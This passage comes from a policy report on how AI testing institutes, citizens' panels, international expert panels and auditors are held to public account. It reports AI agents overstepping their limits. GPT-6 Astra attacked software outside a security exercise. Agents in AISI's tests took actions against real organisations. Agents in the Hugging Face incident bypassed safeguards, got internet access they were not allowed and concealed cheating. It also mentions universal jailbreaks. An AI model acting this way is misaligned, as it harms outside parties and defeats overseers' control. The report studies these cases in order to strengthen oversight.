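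Consultancies also stand to gain if panels become more common. According to Petit and Oleart, Missions Publiques had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before helping to run one. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, much like the Danish foundation that depends on outside funders.

Companies face the same suspicion, with more reason, because they sell the product under discussion. Anthropic's exercise is a partial exception because outsiders can identify something it changed. But a clause about a chatbot's manners would have been much easier for the company to accept than a vote to delay a model. Until a company asks the public a question whose answer could hurt its business, nobody can tell whether it would respect the answer.

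### Panels attached to parliaments

One reply to the charge is to give panels a permanent place in the rules of a parliament. Escobar and Elstub (2026), in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, a report for the charity Carnegie UK, set out four ways to do this in the UK's four legislatures:

- Members of parliament could call a panel when they want one, with dedicated staff to run it.
- A public petition with enough signatures could trigger a panel.
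- A standing citizens' council could work alongside panels on particular issues.
- A second chamber, drawn by lot, could sit permanently.

Escobar and Elstub argue that clear rules reduce the risk of manipulation, tokenism and neglect. They also warn that people lose trust when an institution ignores or exploits their contributions, so a panel poorly connected to the institution it advises can do more harm than having no panel.

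Rules would help prevent governments from neglecting a panel's messages. If the Belgian ministry had been required to answer each of the nine messages publicly within six months, it would have had to say which ones it had taken to the Council and why it had dropped the rest. The panel would still have been at L1 on the Democracy Levels, because the ministry could have refused everything as long as it gave reasons. The requirement would also have been much more useful if the panel had been asked for specific proposals, since vague messages tend to get vague replies.

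A duty to respond does not correct a slanted question or a one-sided list of experts. For this reason, Petit and Oleart regard making panels permanent as a danger. The Commission has held six panels since 2022, and they fear that regular panels controlled by the same officials will make existing policy look more democratic each time. They would rather connect panels to parties, trade unions and campaign groups, which can continue the argument after a panel ends. This would bring back the organised interests that selection by lot is meant to keep at a distance, but those groups could act as witnesses and critics without holding seats.

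Of the four designs, the petition does the most to limit the government's control over the question, because people outside parliament can raise a subject that the government would prefer to avoid. A petition might ask whether developers should be free to release AI models that can break into computer networks. Officials could still soften the wording unless the rules prohibited this, and a well-funded company could also gather signatures. A panel called by members of parliament would be easier to set up, but where the government controls the majority, the opposition would also need the right to call one.

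## Government institutes that test AI models

The UK and US governments created institutes in 2023 to test what AI models can do, such as whether a model can break into computer networks. Parliaments and citizens' panels need this information to debate whether a company should release a model. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also had legal powers to examine models itself. These bodies have more access to unreleased AI models than any other public institution, but they answer mainly to ministers and officials, and the British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission.

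### How the UK institute assesses a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its forerunner, a government taskforce, started in 2023 with £100 million. When the UK government introduced the institute later that year, it argued that governments could not make good policy on AI without understanding the technology better. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. By February 2026 AISI and its partners had also raised £27 million to fund outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

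An assessment starts with an agreement between AISI and the developer. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The developer decides when to hand over a model and which version to provide. It may also let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, an option ordinary customers cannot buy, so that testers can measure what the model can do.

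Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access and had to establish whether the model's cyber skills were a large advance. AISI was well placed to judge this because it had tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires the model to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

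The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

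AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

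AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no active defenders.

### What AISI tells developers, ministers and the public

The institutes tell developers about weaknesses in their safeguards so that the developers can fix them before many people use the model. As one measure of progress, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports how long AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. It took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

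The Prime Minister received AISI's latest results on OpenAI's models before the public did, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI's advice also reaches the government through its vice-chair, Jade Leung, who is security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office announced both roles together in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

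AISI publishes blog posts, technical papers and a regular report on trends in frontier AI. DSIT says the trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations. That is appropriate for a testing body, but it leaves someone else to work out policy options, and the assessment offices that could do so have no agreed way of getting AISI's unpublished results.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested, among other things, whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The test ran entirely inside a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol,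 and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These results and those of the test run outside the company can both be right, because a model may behave well in routine work and badly when it is stuck on a hard attack problem. But the outside test makes OpenAI's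 comparison much less reassuring.

AISI published its own post on 28 September, but Socket was already discussing the findings early that month, apparently because OpenAI had included them in the system card. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but it is odd for the public to first hear a government tester's findings from the company it tested.

AISI also tested Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range took five months to build and has better security than The Last Ones, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it published these results, which combine Engadget's figures with those in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

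| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had helped review the design of the range. It published advice alongside the results, including a warning to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes the NCSC's caution that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

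AISI is most useful to the public when it gives advice like this, which a hospital's IT manager could act on the same day. However, the people who had to defend their networks heard about the danger two weeks after OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on the market. The company says AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, which lowers the risk.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

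In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, with live internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm.

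AISI made the incident public a week later, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, which is unusually frank for a government body. It also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but AISI picked the reviewer itself and was still settling the review's scope with it. A body that runs dangerous experiments should probably have less say over who examines its mistakes.

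The incident also gives developers a reason to set conditions for their testers. When OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra in August, it said it would recommend security measures to outside organisations running the riskier tests. These measures may well be sensible, but a developer could also use security conditions to rule out a test it dislikes.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

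The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the UK's taskforce had received. A year after its creation, the institute and its UK counterpart, AISI, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

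In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new mission put more emphasis on voluntary standards, helping American companies, and assessing foreign models, but kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber skills. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and the institutes can test it without the permission they need for unreleased American models.

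More companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early access to powerful models. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, but do not have to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR Group, which describes the change as a minor win for industry. The government's assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, but they will also involve other agencies. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating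 voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) among them, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking. The findings may therefore reach more of the government, but they might not be published.

CAISI still has no basis in statute, so a president can redirect it as easily as in 2025. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding. In late November Obernolte hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through the House before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) puts CAISI's share at $100 million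 a year from 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times the 2024 figure, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House proposal that would put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. If Congress ties CAISI's future to that proposal, members who want a strong testing institute may have to vote against the proposal to protect their states' laws.

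A competing bill would make testing compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out how it would work:

1. A developer gives the NSA access to a powerful model before its release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
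2. The NSA has 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and can take another 30.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead anyway.

The last rule protects companies from endless delay, but it would also allow an understaffed NSA to approve models by default. Although the NSA has specialists with security clearances, an intelligence agency is poorly suited to informing the public. The bill is in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules, but a Democratic Congress and a Republican president still have to agree on them.

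### The EU AI Office

The EU relies less on developers' consent. Its AI Act makes the European Commission, through its AI Office, responsible for supervising the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

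The Commission can begin by requiring a developer to hand over documents and information, including the results of the developer's own safety tests. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Afterwards it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

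A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs from a developer. This gives people outside the executive a formal way to raise a question, which neither AISI nor CAISI offers. But the Commission may decide not to act on an alert, so the panel cannot start an investigation by itself.

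The Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, and it is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to models that a company uses only internally. The Commission also wants to attract AI investment to Europe, which could make it reluctant to order a recall.

### Whom the testers answer to

The EU's legal powers make a large difference to its answers to the four questions of public accountability. The British and American bodies have few obligations to anyone outside government.

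| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | AISI, within the government's priorities | CAISI, within the administration's priorities | The Commission, after an alert from the panel or on its own initiative |
| Who can obtain the evidence? | AISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The Commission, by law |
| Who sees the findings? | Developers and ministers, then the public in part | Developers and agencies, then the public in part | The Commission and the developer, with limits on publishing trade secrets |
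| Who must answer them? | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, if the Commission requires measures |

Ministers have already influenced which questions AISI studies. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on security and crime. A critic quoted by UKAuthority was deeply concerned that the new remit explicitly excluded bias in AI applications. AI Now (2025), a research institute, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The change was less complete than the critics feared, as AISI has since studied whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI affects productivity at work. But Parliament did not make the decision, and ministers could narrow the remit again.

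In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about suggestions that some developers had refused to give AISI access to unreleased models. It asked the next government to list the models AISI had tested, summarise the findings, report whether developers had made changes as a result, and name any developer that had refused access. A standing duty to report this information each year would be an easy improvement. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

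On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, and quoted a letter that AISI's directors had written to him the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors warned that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

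10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. So the warning quickly reached Parliament and produced a response, which is more than most technology assessments achieve. But the letter was addressed to the Prime Minister, who decided when MPs would see it. Another prime minister might have kept it private, in which case MPs would not have known what to ask for.

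### Whether testing depends on closeness

Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that testers who kept their distance from developers and government would have little to test. A developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model with its filters off because it trusts AISI to keep secrets and because AISI cannot fine it. If any weakness AISI found could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would advise it to show as little as possible. Close ties to government also help because NCSC specialists know how real attackers work, and Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews.

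Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. AISI published an embarrassing result about GPT-6 Astra in September and still got to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so voluntary access can evidently survive some bad publicity. A finding that ought to stop a release would put much more strain on voluntary access, and AISI could then only advise.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, wants the UK to stop relying on permission and consider making transparency a condition of doing business there. Threatening to exclude companies that refuse would give the UK less leverage than it would give the EU, because a company could more easily give up the smaller British market.

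Australia plans to separate testing from enforcement. After an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, while a new regulator would penalise companies that refused them. The institute could then keep a working relationship with developers, although the separation may not reassure them much if the institute has to pass its results to the regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies are covered.

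## International expert panels on AI

Few governments have a testing institute like those in Britain and the United States. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body. Expert panels offer these countries a partial substitute by reviewing published research for many governments at once. A group older than the UN panel, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, writes the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that group and co-chairs the UN panel.

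### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

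More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Two lead writers and three chapter leads organised the work under Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for it. Most of the writers come from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none lists a frontier AI developer as an employer. The report's description of its process does not include criteria for choosing the writers. AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio belongs to, provide the secretariat.

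Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three groups: senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel that governments nominate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a company can point out an error or argue for softer wording but cannot delete text.

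Governments have no veto over the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. According to a UK government membership list from July 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, the advisers are also expected to promote the findings at home. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, who is well placed to do that. The countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, which is a serious gap because American companies develop many of the leading models.

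The UK's procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. On employment, for instance, the writers report that some economists expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

The team also issued two shorter updates between the first and second editions. The second update appeared on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government republished it as *Second key update* (2025).

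### What the 2026 edition settled and what it left open

Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025. They are most definite where somebody has measured an effect or documented a case.

| Subject | What they treat as established | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
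| Biological weapons | Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions | How far physical obstacles still hold people back |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | How common such manipulation will become |
| Employment | Early data show no effect on employment overall, with signs of lower demand for some early-career workers | How large the later effects will be |
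| Progress to 2030 | Current trends are consistent with further improvement | Whether progress will slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically |

Ministers can use the middle column of the table to settle some questions, such as whether criminals use AI. The right-hand column is less helpful, especially its last row, because a government could cite one of the three futures it lists to support almost any policy. To make this range of futures more concrete, the report adds forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

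Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This careful wording describes the limits of the developers' tests, but it is easy to misread as a finding that a novice could succeed.

Bengio and colleagues were unusually blunt about loss of control, which they defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. A few months later, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. People stopped the agents, so the incident did not contradict the report, but it shows the risk of making a flat statement about "current systems" in a document that officials will consult for a year.

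### How the UN panel works

The UN panel rests on a resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It sets out how to choose the panel's 40 members:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.
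3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, balancing regions and genders, with no more than two of the same nationality or from the same employer.
4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, this time over opposition. The United States refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

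The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government. Each year they must produce a report that synthesises existing research and is relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also write thematic briefs. This mandate allows something like the policy options that a parliamentary assessment office offers, though the panel sometimes goes further. For example, it wrote that proactive investment was needed for the many languages that AI serves badly.

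The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report to governments, companies, researchers and others. The chairs of the second Dialogue will then consult governments to find common ground on priorities for international AI governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, so both exclude some of the uses that worry governments most.

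The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It published the report on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. The next annual report will go to the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

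The UN report covers far more than the International AI Safety Report, including education, farming, children's rights and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. Bengio and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to the 2026 edition, and the UN report cites that edition for some of its main points about safety testing. The two reports are therefore not independent, and agreement between them does not amount to two separate confirmations.

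### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents, on 21 September 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* summarises the panel's account of the incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, bypassed the test's safeguards, and gained unauthorised internet access. Some concealed their attempts to cheat.

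*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two readings of the incident. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

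The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because it could already cover an agent that people stop once but might fail to stop the next time. Part of the difference between the two documents lies in this definition, but a legislator who compares them might think that scientists changed their minds between February and September.

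Members of the panel describe the danger in different tones. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

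### Whether governments should approve the summary

The best-known model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help define its questions, review its drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Neither of the AI panels gives governments this power of approval.

Line-by-line approval makes findings harder to disown, because ministers cannot easily dismiss a summary as the work of foreign activists after their own officials accepted every sentence. The governments that negotiated the UN panel argued over how much of this process to copy. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted a loose channel for guidance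 from governments, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel.

Requiring governments to approve the summary, as the IPCC does, could have made the UN panel's report less candid. The report finds that, without rigorous independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Under the IPCC's procedure, both governments would have had to accept that sentence before it could appear in the summary, and either might have insisted on something vaguer. The finding might have survived in the full report, which fewer politicians read.

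Government approval also takes time, but less than people often assume. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and Oweke notes that its approval sessions have become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The UN's biodiversity panel also has governments approve its summaries, but its cycles take about three years, so much of the IPCC's time probably goes on other work, such as the extensive review of drafts. Even three years would be far too slow for frontier AI.

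Scientists can also weaken a report without government involvement. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this smooths over the disagreements the panel has a mandate to document. They are largely right, because the report does not show where its 40 members disagreed. It does present conflicting studies side by side, such as an American one that found a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among young workers in exposed occupations and a Danish one that found almost no effect.

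The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN panel existed, proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add notes to it. This would suit frontier AI better than line-by-line approval, provided the council could not change the text. A government that disliked a finding would have to object in public, and readers could judge its reasons.

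### The four accountability questions

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The chair and writers, within the remit from Bletchley Park | The panel, outside military matters; member states can ask for more |
| Who can obtain the evidence? | Anyone who can read published research | Anyone who can read published research |
| Who sees the findings? | Everyone | Everyone |
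| Who must answer them? | Nobody | Nobody, though governments discuss the report every year |

Both panels publish well, but their access to evidence is poor. They don't test models and can't require companies to hand over documents. The UN panel notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Governments then publish only part of what they learn, and the panels summarise that part. If a company withholds a result, it will be missing from the summary, and the writers may not know it exists.

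Adding reviewers would not fix the panel's reliance on published evidence, because most reviewers read the same literature. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who reviews a draft might know from an unpublished test that a sentence is already out of date, but has no evident duty to say so. The brief on the Hugging Face incident had better evidence than usual because OpenAI and outside investigators, including METR, had published detailed accounts in August. If OpenAI had kept the incident to itself and Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

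Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of relying on developers' evidence despite warning against doing so. This is a little harsh with regard to benchmark scores, since many of the panel's come from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation. But outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use, so the panel should at least state who produced each important result and on what terms.

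UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the September brief by encouraging experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. These experts could tell panel members where the published record is misleading. However, readers could not check what the panel cited from private conversations, and the panel would depend on the companies' willingness to talk. The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office is better placed because it can ask the Commission to use its legal powers to obtain information.

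Dependence on companies also raises the question of members' own interests. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found no published disclosures. (The IPCC also keeps its members' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.) Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed the companies it assesses. Such an allegation would be much easier to check if the declarations were published.

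On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration insisting that AI remain under human direction and control. They also called for states to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The brief is very unlikely to have prompted the declaration, because governments rarely negotiate one in a day, but it gave them new evidence to cite.

The panel writes reports for governments that may be able to end it if they dislike its findings. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The current members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, so they will still be serving when that session begins.

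## Independent auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

The UN panel could describe the Hugging Face incident in detail partly because OpenAI had let three outside researchers into its offices to study it. Independent auditors and embedded evaluators with this kind of access see material that no parliament or citizens' panel has seen.

How much the public gains from an audit depends on who writes the standard, who approves the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may inspect, who receives the report, and what happens if the report is unfavorable. A weakness in any of these can undermine the others. For example, a strict standard does little good if the developer can hire an auditor who never asks for the relevant records.

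### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the first US state law to require audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

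The developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers the Act's requirements for a safety framework, the document that governs how a company assesses catastrophic risks from its models. If a company promised in its framework to test every new model for its ability to break into networks, but to act only at a level of skill that no model is likely to reach, an auditor could truthfully report that the company kept every promise. The Act offers some protection by requiring a developer to review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

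The developer also chooses the auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This presumably rules out owning shares but not the audit fee, since developers could not otherwise hire an auditor.

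The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a hospital that suspected a lenient audit could not sue under it.

### Voluntary audits in California

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813, which became law on 9 September, creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

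Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has an office that calls the bill's framework voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency directs it and has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that the senator's office reposted. An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have had a state commission write two sets of standards for developers, one for meeting the law's requirements and another for substantially exceeding them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

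AB 1405 regulates the auditors rather than the developers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and must turn down an audit if a business or personal interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General (CalMatters). In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

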